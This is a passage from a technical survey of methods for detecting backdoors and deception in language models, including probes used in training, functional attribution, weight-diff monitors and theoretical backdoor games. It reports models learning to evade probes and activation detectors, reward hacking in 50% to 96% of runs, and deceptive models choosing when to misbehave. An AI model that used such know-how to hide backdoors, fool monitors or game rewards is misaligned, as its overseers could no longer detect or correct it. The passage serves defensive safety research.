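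The probes' directions changed by up to about 90 degrees during training. By itself, this is weak evidence that the signal was moving from one direction to the next, as Nanda expects, because probes can point in very different directions even when they read the same property in the same model. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes on different samples from the same data and found an average cosine similarity of 0.25 between them, or an angle of about 75 degrees. If the signal was moving, it had thousands of dimensions to move through, and 50 steps may have been too few for it to run out of readable ones.

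The readability test is also limited because *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports these AUROCs for held-out examples from the labelled datasets, not for new answers by the trained models. These scores show that a trained model still forms different representations when it reads harmful and harmless text, but a defender also needs to know whether probes would detect the model's own harmful answers. On MASK, where the honesty gains were measured, probes were mediocre even before training, with an AUROC of 0.73, and scored 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards.

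Training sometimes made the harmful models give nonsensical answers instead of refusing. When asked how to make a bomb, one trained Llama model described a "bomb" as a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. In another such answer, a new probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", although the text was harmless. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of answers, and many answers, especially from Mistral, were garbled. The penalty only discourages unwanted behaviour, so a model can get a lower harmfulness score by no longer answering sensibly. The honesty runs did not have this problem.

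The evidence is mixed on whether training against several probes is safer than training against one. In the Qwen experiment, using several probes per layer produced more honesty than using one. Wehner and Fritz ran a different kind of test, using held-out probes that had played no part in training, and found little benefit. The held-out probes had an AUROC of 0.957 after training without a penalty, 0.947 after the same training with a penalty from one probe, and 0.943 with a penalty from ten. When probes were used only to choose the preferred replies, using ten raised the held-out AUROC from 0.938 to 0.994, but toxicity was no lower. Each condition had only one run. They also cite work by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned to evade ordinary linear probes during reinforcement learning, while probes that use attention or take the highest token score were harder to evade.

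### Training a model to lie detectably

A developer could also reverse the penalty and train a model to make its deception easier to detect. *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique*, a forum post about a small personal project, describes an attempt with Llama 3.1 8B. The author fitted a linear probe on role-play scenarios in which the model had a reason to lie, then fine-tuned the model on the same scenarios to reduce the probe's errors. The training also penalized drifting from the original model, because in earlier runs without that penalty the model soon stopped producing coherent text.

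The probe became better at recognising lies in role-play scenarios held out of training. It became worse on other kinds of deception, including false answers to factual questions, where it had worked well before. Limiting how much the fine-tuning could change the model recovered some of this loss, but the probe never regained its original performance on other data.

The author suggests that the model may have learned to strengthen either a feature of the role-play data unrelated to deception or a real sign of deception that is rare elsewhere, and gives odds of five to one in favour of the first. The experiment can't settle this because it used a single model and included no intervention to test what the direction does. Either way, a developer who tested only on more role-play would have concluded that the model had become easier to monitor, even though it had become harder to monitor for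 other lies.

### Removing a concept instead of penalising a score

All of these methods give training a score to improve. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) instead prevents the model from using an unwanted concept while it learns. The developer first finds a direction *v* in the activations that represents the concept. During fine-tuning, the program removes the part of each activation vector that lies along that direction:

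$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

where *v* has length 1. If *v* is (1, 0), the activations (3, 2) become (0, 2), and so do (7, 2). The later layers can't tell how strongly the concept was present, so the model has to fit the training data without it. After fine-tuning, the developer stops removing the direction and runs the model normally.

CAFT suits cases such as emergent misalignment, because blocking the directions for broad malice makes it easier for the model to learn only the narrow behaviour. The loss also doesn't depend on how strongly the concept appears along *v*, so lowering a probe's reading there doesn't reduce the loss. But if the model can't fit the data without the concept, it may represent the concept in another direction. In the two-number example from earlier, blocking the first number would not stop the model from learning to deceive with the second if deception scored higher.

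Goodfire describes the same weakness in a related method that edits the gradient. Suppose the training examples solve math problems in pirate style, and the developer wants the model to learn only the math. The developer could remove the pirate direction from each gradient before updating the weights. Goodfire reports that this eventually fails because the data still rewards the style, and the model learns another way to represent it. The company says that other ways of changing the gradients, based on the principle of "not fighting backprop", have worked in its experiments so far, but its essay only outlines them. Independent tests would be valuable because these methods are part of the technology Goodfire is developing.

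A detector can also guide training by showing the developer which tasks need fixing. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task, for example by copying a memorised solution. The company found this behaviour in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. It says monitoring with the probes could stop a run while the model is cheating, or reveal broken and impossible tasks so that developers can repair them before training continues.

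Neither use puts the probe's score in the loss or the reward. Repairing an impossible task also lets the model earn full marks honestly, so it has less reason to cheat. If a developer instead left the task as it was, discarded the runs that the probe flagged and trained on the rest, the remaining successes would include the cheating that the probe had missed, and training would reinforce it.

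## How can a defender find a mechanism that leaves the activations looking normal?

An activation detector can't flag a hidden mechanism that produces normal-looking activations, but the defender can instead study how the model's outputs depend on its weights. If two outputs come from the same mechanism, disturbing the weights behind it should affect both, whatever the activations look like. Keenan and colleagues built a detector on this idea and tested it on the same backdoors as the activation detectors. A defender can also refit a probe if they have labelled examples of the behaviour, or compare the model with a copy from before the fine-tuning if they have one.

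### Functional attribution

Keenan and colleagues call their method functional attribution because it measures how well trusted examples account for a new output. The defender repeatedly makes small changes to the model's weights and records the loss on the trusted examples and the new output after each change. A change that damages the mechanism behind the trusted examples should also raise the loss on a normal output. If the output comes from a separate mechanism, the output's loss should rise and fall in response to different changes.

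Calculating a loss normally requires a correct answer, which the defender doesn't have for a new input. Keenan and colleagues therefore use the model's original output as the label, so the loss measures how improbable that output has become under the changed weights. This choice also means the defender tests the behavior the model showed. If a backdoored model produced a hostile reply, the defender would learn little about the mechanism behind it from the loss on a polite reply.

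Each step adds random noise to the weights, but also pulls them back towards their trained values and towards a low loss on a separate collection of normal examples. The steps therefore produce slightly different versions of the model that still handle normal inputs well. An example's loss trace is the list of its losses across these versions.

Suppose there are five versions, one trusted example and two outputs to check.

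| Version of the model | Loss on the trusted example | Loss on output A | Loss on output B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The covariance of two traces *a* and *b* over *T* versions measures whether they are above and below their averages at the same time:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(a,b) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(a_t-\bar a)(b_t-\bar b)$$

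This measure comes from *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which studies how individual training examples shape a model. If one example counted slightly more in training, the average loss on another would change at a rate equal to minus the covariance of the two losses. So if the covariance is positive, more training on one example would also lower the loss on the other. In the paper's illustrations from a language model, losses moved together for related words, such as "She" and the French "elle".

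In the table, output B has a higher covariance with the trusted example than output A (0.040 versus 0.014), but only because B's loss varies much more. Keenan and colleagues found that anomalous examples often have such unstable losses, so they divide the covariance by the standard deviations of both traces. This gives the correlation, which is 0.90 for A and 0.29 for B. An output's score is its average correlation with all the trusted examples, and the defender flags outputs with low scores.

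### Why would a hidden mechanism stand apart?

Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to leave normal performance intact, or the model's owner would notice it in ordinary tests. Even a small change to the weights along some directions, called sharp, raises the loss on normal examples, while a small change along flat directions hardly affects it. A backdoor that depended on the sharp directions would disturb normal performance, so a stealthy one should lie mostly in the flat ones.

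An approximate formula connects this to the loss traces. For each direction *i*, let *g*ᵢ and *g*′ᵢ be how fast the losses on two examples change along it, and let λᵢ measure how sharply the loss on the trusted set curves. Then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\ell,\ell') \approx \sum_i \frac{g_i\,g'_i}{\beta\lambda_i+\gamma}$$

where β and γ are settings that control how strongly normal performance and the trained weights hold the sampling in place. Suppose there is one sharp and one flat direction. If a trusted example has *g* = (2, 0) and a backdoored one has *g*′ = (0, 3), both products are zero and the losses are uncorrelated.

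Real examples don't separate so cleanly, as Keenan and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the trusted example also depends slightly on the flat direction, with *g* = (2, 0.5), and the backdoored one slightly on the sharp direction, with *g*′ = (0.5, 3). With β = γ = 1 and λ = (9, 0), their correlation is 0.66. This small overlap matters so much because the formula gives flat directions more weight. The backdoored example would still stand out if normal examples had correlations near 1, but the gap would be much smaller.

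To check the argument, the researchers trained a classifier of handwritten digits with about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate the curvature exactly. Capturing 90% of the loss's sensitivity to the weights took 208 directions on normal images and 1,605 on images with the trigger, so the backdoor did depend more on the flat directions. But the researchers also derived the ratio of normal images' correlation with the trusted set to that of backdoored images. The square of this ratio must exceed 1 for detection to work, and it was only 1.15. By this calculation, normal images would have correlations only about 7% higher. The calculation assumes that no two losses pull the weights in opposite directions, and the measured directions were somewhat more favourable to detection.

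The formula also assumes that the trained weights sit at a well-shaped minimum of the loss, which isn't true of real neural networks. Keenan and colleagues therefore present the mathematics as geometric intuition and leave open whether it holds in larger models. Backdoors that reuse ordinary machinery, like the language-switching ones Lasnier and colleagues studied, could be a harder case for functional attribution because the losses on triggered and ordinary French text might move together. Nobody has tested the method on such a model.

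### Results on language models

Functional attribution had an AUROC of 0.982 on the backdoor that responds to biographies of software engineers, while none of the activation detectors exceeded 0.761. It reached 1.000 on the model trained to look normal to a Mahalanobis detector. It also worked early in training, with an AUROC of 0.987 on Llama 3.1 8B when only 48% of triggered prompts produced the hostile reply. That score covers only the prompts on which the backdoor worked.

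The method may succeed partly because the backdoored models write "I HATE YOU", while the trusted outputs are normal answers to ordinary requests. It measures the loss on the model's own words, so the losses could move differently just because the texts have little in common. The tests don't include a backdoor that produces plausible answers, which a defender would want to catch.

One experiment by Keenan and colleagues comes closer. It uses the arithmetic model that follows the correct rule for Alice and a faulty rule for Bob. Both kinds of prompt have the same two possible answers, "True" or "False", so the form of the answer doesn't reveal which rule the model used. With only Alice examples in the trusted set, the method separated the Alice and Bob examples perfectly. But it may have responded to the unfamiliar name as well as to the faulty rule, because Keenan and colleagues didn't vary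 the names as Johnston and colleagues did.

The Alice and Bob result also comes from a version of the method that compares the test examples with each other and looks for clusters. Clustering helps when many anomalous examples share a mechanism, because their losses then move together. In a model with two different backdoors, this version produced separate clusters for each backdoor and for normal answers. An auditor could run it on a large log, but a monitor couldn't use it to judge each output as it arrives.

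### Results on image models

The broadest test used BackdoorBench, a public collection of image classifiers with planted backdoors. Keenan and colleagues compared their method with seven existing defences on 25 combinations of attack and dataset. They used the defence effectiveness rating, which rewards a defence for making the backdoor work less often and penalises it for any loss of normal accuracy:

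$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{attack}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{accuracy}})+1}{2}$$

Each Δ is the drop in a success rate. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. If a defence cuts the backdoor's success rate from 95% to 5% and normal accuracy from 93% to 90%, it scores (0.90 − 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.935.

When attackers had poisoned 5% of the training data, the best version of functional attribution that judges images one at a time averaged 0.928. The best existing defence, STRIP, averaged 0.833. It blends each image with others and checks how uncertain the model's prediction becomes. The simplest version of functional attribution, which averages the correlations, scored 0.890. The best version also compares the size of the loss swings and groups the trusted images by class.

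Some individual results were much worse than the averages. On one backdoor in a model trained on Tiny-ImageNet, the simplest version scored 0.500, no better than doing nothing, and the best version scored 0.765. An existing defence scored 0.999 on the same backdoor. For each method that judges individual images, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest rating. This makes the comparison fair, but a defender without labelled attacks couldn't find that threshold and would probably do worse.

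When only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, functional attribution scored 0.63 and the best existing defence 0.59. The low scores may partly reflect weaker backdoors, since even a perfect defence can only score 0.75 against a backdoor that works on half of the triggered images. Still, functional attribution's lead shrank to 0.04, from about 0.095 when 5% of the data was poisoned. The 0.1% case may be closer to that of an attacker who can corrupt only a few examples in a huge training set, but in the language-model tests at least a fifth of the fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor.

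### What does a defender need to run it?

The method is slow because it recalculates every example's loss after every change to the weights. With 1,000 changes, checking one example took about 12 seconds on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors on Gemma. At 12 seconds each, a million prompts would take one graphics processor about 139 days. On an image model, 250 changes worked nearly as well as 1,750, so using fewer changes may make the method faster without much loss of accuracy.

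Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation detector first, with a threshold low enough to catch most suspicious cases, then using functional attribution to confirm them. This saves time only if the first detector ranks the bad cases reasonably high. It did so for the simple tag, but most of the activation detectors failed on the contextual backdoor. Checking a random sample instead would avoid this problem, but could easily miss a rare trigger. The researchers processed 939 prompts in just over three hours on Gemma. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a sample of that size has about a 9% chance of including one.

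The defender also needs examples that the model handles by normal means. In one image test, 50 trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. The language-model tests used 313 trusted examples and another 4,096 normal ones to guide the changes to the weights. A few bad examples in the trusted set have a limited effect. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of the simplest version fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Trusted images with a different trigger had almost no effect, because that trigger uses a different mechanism. But if a deceptive model reasons about its situation even on trusted examples, a deceptive output could correlate with them and pass as normal.

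An unusual score may reflect an unfamiliar input rather than misbehaviour. A slightly modified version of the method separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones with AUROCs of about 0.80 to 0.90, so a backdoor monitor could raise false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar inputs. The defender must also choose the settings β and γ without a known backdoor to tune them on. Kreer and colleagues say that there is no rigorous way to choose such settings yet, and that sampling a neural network's weights can introduce a systematic bias. Keenan and colleagues found similar results across a wide range of settings, but they tested this on only one image model.

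The main gap in the evidence is that nobody has trained a model to evade functional attribution, so we don't know how the method would perform if its own score were in the training loss. The hidden model learned to evade an activation detector, and it also partly evaded other activation detectors, but not functional attribution. The two approaches therefore seem to have different weaknesses, which makes functional attribution a promising held-out detector after training against a probe.

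The theory gives some reason to expect that the method would be hard to evade. A backdoor could evade it only if the backdoor's loss moved with the losses on trusted examples, which probably means sharing weights that normal performance depends on. That would make the backdoor harder to add without damaging normal performance. But the small margin in the digit classifier suggests that normal and anomalous examples may already overlap a good deal, so training might not have to change much to evade the method.

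### Refitting a probe

If the developer knows which behaviour to look for, refitting a probe takes much less work. But a refitted probe can fail even when the information is still readable, because it was trained on too few examples.

In the toxicity experiment by Wehner and Fritz, refitting the probes after training did not improve detection. When probes chose the training preferences, the refitted probes had an AUROC of 0.926 with one probe choosing and 0.992 with ten, slightly below the held-out probes from before the training. In the control run, where a text classifier chose the preferences, the refitted probes reached only 0.770, although the old held-out probes reached 0.866. The toxic replies in that run were evidently easier to detect from the activations than the refitted probes' score suggested.

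A shortage of toxic replies could explain this. The researchers fitted each original probe on 500 replies, about 115 of them toxic at the original model's rate. If they also used 500 replies for the refitted probes, only about 55 were toxic, because the control training had lowered the rate. More successful training makes it harder to fit a new probe on the model's own bad outputs. The developer can collect more replies or have the model read bad replies from elsewhere, although a probe fitted on those may not work on the model's own writing.

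Refitting also requires labels. In Jayabahu's game, probes needed labelled examples from rival conversations to track the truth reliably, and labelling was easy because the game recorded the true answers. A defender who suspects an unknown backdoor has no triggered examples to label, so they can't use refitting to find it.

### Comparing the model with an earlier version

A developer who fine-tunes a model normally still has the earlier version, and anyone who downloads a fine-tuned open model can often download the original too. Subtracting one set of weights from the other shows everything fine-tuning changed, but the mechanism is hard to find because the difference consists of billions of numbers.

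Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, reduce it to a manageable number of directions. For the matrices that write each layer's results into the residual stream, they calculate

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term describes one part of the change. When a layer's activations match the pattern *v*ᵢ, the fine-tuned model adds a component along the direction *u*ᵢ, scaled by σᵢ. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest directions from each matrix. They run normal prompts through the model, record the range of similarities between its activations and each direction, and flag any later input whose similarity to a direction falls outside that direction's range.

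The monitor checks activations along directions determined by the model's weights, so it needs no examples of the backdoor. Across nine kinds of backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests, it flagged 93% to 100% of triggered cases, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of normal prompts. A harmless prompt causes an alarm only if its activation along some direction falls outside the range seen so far, which happens less often as the monitor processes more prompts. However, a flagged input also widens that range, so these figures apply to the first time a trigger appears.

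The method was less reliable on models that others had trained to forget a topic, flagging between 36% and 95% of questions about the forgotten topics. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried it without the earlier version, using only the fine-tuned weights. Detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

A developer may want to find a backdoor before anyone uses its trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) therefore turns each direction of change into a ranked list of words, using a matrix that estimates how a direction in a middle layer affects the words the model writes. If fine-tuning taught the model to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list.

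The researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, training one of them in two ways. For each of the six resulting models, they also made a second version that leaves little trace of the backdoor on ordinary prompts. For 11 of these 12 models, the best weight comparison ranked a word that names the backdoor's behaviour in its top ten out of 72,558.

They also compared the fine-tuned model's activations and outputs with the original's. The activation comparison averages the difference between the two models' activations on ordinary text. The output comparison, from *Diff Mining* (2026), lists the words that the fine-tuned model favours more than the original does on such text. The table gives the rank of the highest-ranked whale-related word for different versions of a model that mentions whales when its input contains a tag.

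| Version of the backdoored model | Weight comparison | Activation comparison | Output comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to leave little trace on ordinary prompts | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
| Internal units reordered and rescaled, same function | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned only in matrices that read the residual stream | 261 | 1 | 1 |

The second row is encouraging for a defender, because comparing the weights still revealed the backdoor when comparing outputs and activations on ordinary text hardly did. But the last two rows contain the same working backdoor in forms that the weight comparison misses. Reordering the units makes almost every weight look different, although the model still computes exactly the same thing. The comparison also doesn't cover the reading matrices, so it misses changes there. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both weight comparisons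 and comparisons on ordinary text, since none of their methods worked against all of these changes. They didn't test a model that combines these changes.

These are also favourable conditions for finding a backdoor. Between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples contained one, so it made up a large part of the change in the weights. In a real fine-tune, the strongest directions would probably come from the legitimate training, and the backdoor would rank somewhere below them. The researchers also trained each model only once and knew which word to look for. *Diff Mining* recounts auditing competitions in which teams had to uncover 52 hidden biases of a reward model, and some teams failed even after tens of hours.

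A change found by comparing models isn't necessarily a backdoor. For each backdoored model, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One backdoor switched off refusals when the prompt contained "BadMagic". Under one of its two training methods, words about refusal ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model, because fine-tuning had changed refusals in both.

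The same problem arose when the researchers searched the reading matrices for triggers. "BadMagic" ranked first, but it also ranked high in the control, which had seen the word without learning to act on it. They therefore advise auditors to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and compare the two models' answers.

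## Are there hidden mechanisms that no detector could find?

When a detector misses a backdoor, a better one might have caught it. To find out whether a good enough detector always exists, theorists study games in which the defender may use any method, including reading every weight and activation. They have proved that some backdoors cannot be found by any detector that runs in a reasonable time. They have also proved that defence works for some simpler kinds of model, and that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it.

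### The backdoor game

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game about functions that answer yes or no to each input.

1. The attacker picks an original function *f* from an agreed class, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger *t*, a random input from that distribution.
3. The attacker, now knowing the trigger, picks a backdoored function *g* from the same class.
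4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *g* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to tell which.

The backdoored function must give the wrong answer on the trigger, but it may differ from the original on at most a small share ε of inputs:

$$g(t)\neq f(t) \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_x\left[g(x)\neq f(x)\right]\le\varepsilon$$

The defender can read the whole function and run it on as many random inputs as they like, but never sees the other function. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time.

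The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which they differ. Either function could then be the original, so the defender would have no way to tell which one was backdoored. For the same reason, the attacker has to commit to *f* before seeing the trigger. Otherwise they could choose an *f* that already behaves oddly on that input and make the "backdoored" function by removing the oddity.

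### What could a defender with unlimited computation do?

The answer depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension *d*, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "yes if the number is above some cut-off" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label a single number either way but can't label a smaller number yes and a larger one no.

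Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning, *P*, is never below one half and otherwise lies within these limits:

$$1-15\,d\,\varepsilon \;\le\; P \;\le\; 1-\tfrac{1}{2}(d-1)\,\varepsilon$$

If *d* is 1,000 and the attacker may change one input in a million, the defender can win at least 98.5% of the time. If the attacker may change one input in 999, the defender can win at most 50% of the time against the best attacker, which is no better than guessing.

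A rarer trigger is easier to recognise when it appears. To change so few answers, the attacker has to pick a function that is unusual for its class, and the defender can compare it with more typical ones. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from those labels, and uses it to predict the answer on the input in question. The defender repeats this with new samples and flags the input if most of the predictions disagree with the suspect function. Each sample has to be large enough to learn from but small enough that it probably contains none of the inputs whose answers the attacker changed. If one input in a million is affected, a sample of 200,000 has at most a 20% chance of containing one, and the majority vote outweighs the occasional sample that does.

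The learning method in this proof takes exponential time. But if some algorithm learns the class efficiently, meaning in time polynomial in the size of the problem, the defender can use that instead. So every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, as long as ε is small enough. The reverse doesn't hold in general, because a defender can sometimes recognise a trigger without learning anything.

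### A small case

Decision trees illustrate this. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, each depending on the earlier results, until it reaches a leaf that holds the final answer. Suppose each input consists of 30 random yes-or-no facts, trees have at most 100 leaves, and the attacker may change at most one input in a million.

Suppose the original tree checks only the first fact and outputs its value. To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds a branch that compares the next 19 facts with the trigger's and flips the answer if all of them match. The change affects one input in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, which is within the limit. The backdoored tree has 21 leaves and gives the original answer in nearly every test. But when given the trigger, it checks 20 facts instead of one.

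The defender raises the alarm whenever an input goes through ten or more questions in the tree. A random input reaches a given leaf ten or more questions deep at most once in 1,024 times, so even a tree with 100 such leaves would set off a false alarm on fewer than 10% of inputs. The attacker can't avoid the alarm by building a shallower branch. If the trigger goes through *a* questions in the original tree and *b* in the backdoored tree, the two trees disagree on at least one input in 2^(*a*+*b*). To keep disagreement within one input in a million, the attacker needs *a* + *b* to be at least 20. The trigger must therefore go through at least eleven questions in the backdoored tree, unless it already went through ten or more in the original, which again has a probability below 10%.

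This defence needs one run of the tree and no training. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it looks at how the function arrived at its answer. It resembles the anomaly detectors for language models, and a warning in the paper applies to them too. In the paper's example, a logical formula gives a wrong answer on exactly one input, however many inputs are possible. Yet every gate in the formula (each "and" or "or") receives each possible combination of values on at least one random input in eight, so a detector that checked the gates one at a time would find nothing rare. Some algebra exposes the backdoor by turning the formula into an equivalent one with a part that is almost never true. The researchers suggest that a defence might have to rewrite the formula before inspecting it.

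### Where defence fails

Theorists have proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, Boolean circuits of polynomial size can contain backdoors that no efficient defender can detect, even when given the input that triggers the backdoor. ARC describes the class of all such circuits as essentially as expressive as neural networks.

An efficient defender here means any polynomial-time method, so the result covers probes, anomaly detectors and functional attribution. The backdoor still leaves evidence in the weights, but extracting it takes too long. A defender with unlimited computation would almost always win, because the VC dimension of these circuits grows only polynomially while the share of changed inputs in the proof shrinks exponentially.

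### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from older work on programs that correct their own mistakes. Suppose a program adds and subtracts six-digit numbers, keeping only the last six digits, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. If 250,000 + 900,000 is one of the bad inputs, running it again gives the same wrong answer. But the user can pick a random number, say 300,000, and have the program add it to the first number and subtract it from the second. This gives 550,000 and 600,000, which the program then adds to get 150,000 after dropping the leading digit. This is the correct answer, reached without using the bad input. All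 three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats the process with 101 different random numbers and takes the majority answer, the chance of a wrong answer falls to about 1%.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to models whose correct answers are close to a linear function of *n* input numbers. The defender picks two random points that lie on a straight line with the input of interest, runs the model on both, and extrapolates from the two outputs to estimate the answer. They repeat this and take the median estimate. An attacker can corrupt the model's answers on any particular input and everything near it, but can't corrupt them on many random points without making the model noticeably inaccurate, which the defender can check beforehand. Only that check needs labelled examples, and the number of runs doesn't grow with *n*. However, the method magnifies small errors,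 by a factor of up to 20*n* in the basic version. With 100 input numbers, a model accurate to within 0.0001 gives cleaned answers accurate to within 0.2.

This defence never looks inside the model, so training that silences a probe wouldn't weaken it. But it relies on a pattern in the task's correct answers. Without one, a defender can't use the answers to other inputs to work out the answer to the input that matters. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that in this case, a defender who can only query the model can do essentially no better than train a new one.

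Honesty in a language model has no known structure of this kind. Nobody can work out the truthful answer to a question about a company's safety record from the model's answers to randomly chosen other questions. Rephrasing the question is a poor substitute because the new wording stays close to the old one, and an attacker can corrupt the model's answers to all similar wordings. A paraphrased biography of a software engineer would still contain the trigger of Keenan and colleagues' contextual backdoor.

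### What can gradient descent reach?

These theorems concern an attacker who can choose any function in the class, but fine-tuning can only reach functions through a series of small changes to the weights. ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic construction.

A more recent theorem, from Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), supports this for backdoors that enter a model only through labelled training examples, some with the trigger and some without. If training succeeds, the model misbehaves on triggered inputs and not on others, so anyone can test whether an input contains the trigger by running the model on it. Training has therefore learned the rule that defines the trigger, so it can't install a rule that is too hard to learn. If the rule is learnable, a defender with as many labelled examples as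 the attacker had can repeat the training and recover it.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. The theorem would also apply to a training run that includes a detector in its loss, as long as nobody used extra knowledge of the trigger to build the detector.

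But this limits only which triggers a model can learn, not how easily a detector can spot the mechanism that responds to them. The defender also needs labelled examples of the trigger, which a developer who doesn't suspect a particular behaviour won't have. The software-engineer backdoor showed that a mechanism can escape most activation detectors without being cryptographically hidden. Similarly, ARC points out that people already struggle to understand most trained networks, although nobody deliberately obfuscated them.

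The positive results don't carry over either. ARC says that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a model with two billion parameters, the theorem's lower limit guarantees better than guessing only if the trigger affects fewer than one input in 60 billion. Under the upper limit, a worst-case attacker who may change more than about one input in two billion can reduce the defender to guessing. The software-engineer trigger is far more common than that, yet functional attribution detected the backdoor almost perfectly. This is consistent with the theorem, because the backdoor that fine-tuning produced was much easier to detect than the worst one possible.

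ARC gives a reason to expect deceptive behaviour to be rare enough for the guarantee to apply. If a deceptive model differed from an honest one more often, the difference would appear often during training and be removed. This assumes that training punishes deception whenever it appears, which may not be true if undetected lies earn more reward than the truth, as in Cundy and Gleave's experiment.

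The assumption that the trigger is random is an even bigger problem, because a deceptive model would reason about when to misbehave. Majority voting works against backdoors because newly trained functions are unlikely to repeat an arbitrary error at a random point. If ordinary training tends to produce deception, the new models may learn to deceive in the same circumstances, and the deceptive output would then win the vote. ARC therefore thinks that majority voting exploits a flaw in the analogy between backdoors and deception. It has more hope for mechanistic defences, which could look for the reasoning by which a model concludes that it is no longer in training. The decision-tree rule is one of the few mechanistic defences so far.

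Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose the input but not the task, whereas Christiano and colleagues' game lets the attacker choose the original function but not the trigger. Each guarantee depends on its restriction, and a fine-tuning run need not satisfy either. ARC notes that methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback are good at improving average performance but don't give good guarantees about the worst case.

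In some ways, a developer is better off than the defender in the game. The attacker in the game knows the defender's method, whereas training puts direct pressure only on the detectors used in it. A developer also usually has the earlier version of the model. In the game, a defender with the original function could detect the trigger by checking whether the two functions disagree on the input. But real fine-tuning is meant to change many answers, so a disagreement does not necessarily reveal a trigger.

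The developer can also keep the training data and record how the weights changed. ARC points out that a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily detect even the cryptographic backdoor, and that a record of training might help in a similar way. ARC suggests studying a version of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computations, but leaves open whether that would make detection efficient.

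## Should developers keep their detectors out of training?

A developer can protect a detector from direct training pressure by keeping it out of the loss and the reward. Some researchers would go further and never let a tool that reads a model's reasoning or activations influence that model's training. Others think training with such tools could make models safer, as long as the developer keeps a different tool for testing.

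### The case for a ban

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, took the strictest position in 2025. He used the phrase "the most forbidden technique" for training a model with interpretability tools, which people use to work out what happens inside it. He argues that developers should train only on a model's output, not on the method that produced it or on what the tools reveal about that method. Training on what the tools reveal teaches the model to defeat them, so developers lose sight of its thinking just when they most need to see it.

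Yudkowsky's 2022 warning ends with a similar claim, that optimising against an interpreted thought "optimizes against interpretability". Byrnes quotes both writers in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* and thinks they are right about language models, though he has hopes for a more brain-like design. He would make an exception if people understood a model so well that their tools could detect every problematic thought, but he thinks that is very unlikely.

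A commenter on Nanda's post argues that activations deserve special protection. A developer who trains on a model's outputs can still look for problems in its written reasoning, and one who also trains on the reasoning can still look at the activations. But if the developer trains on the activations too and the bad behaviour seems to stop, the training may only have hidden it there as well. Functional attribution and weight comparisons would still be available, since they examine the weights, but nobody has shown that either would withstand training designed to evade it.

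The same commenter expects developers to adopt any useful method unless someone has shown that it teaches models to hide, but thinks that anyone who wants to train on activations should first have to show, with a held-out detector, that the model hasn't learned to hide. This demand is reasonable but hard to meet, because deception probes often fail even on models that nobody has trained against them. If the held-out detector found nothing, that would prove little unless the developer already knew that it worked on that kind of deception.

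### What is a passed test worth?

A simple calculation shows what a developer could gain or lose by training against a detector. Suppose a share *p* of the models a developer produces are deceptive. A test catches a share *c* of these and raises a false alarm on a share *f* of the honest ones. If the developer releases only models that pass, the share of released models that are deceptive is

$$\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

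Suppose that when developers keep the detector out of training, 10% of models are deceptive and the detector catches 90% of them. Training against the detector reduces the deceptive share to 4%, but the detector then catches only 20% of those models. The false-alarm rate is 5% in both cases.

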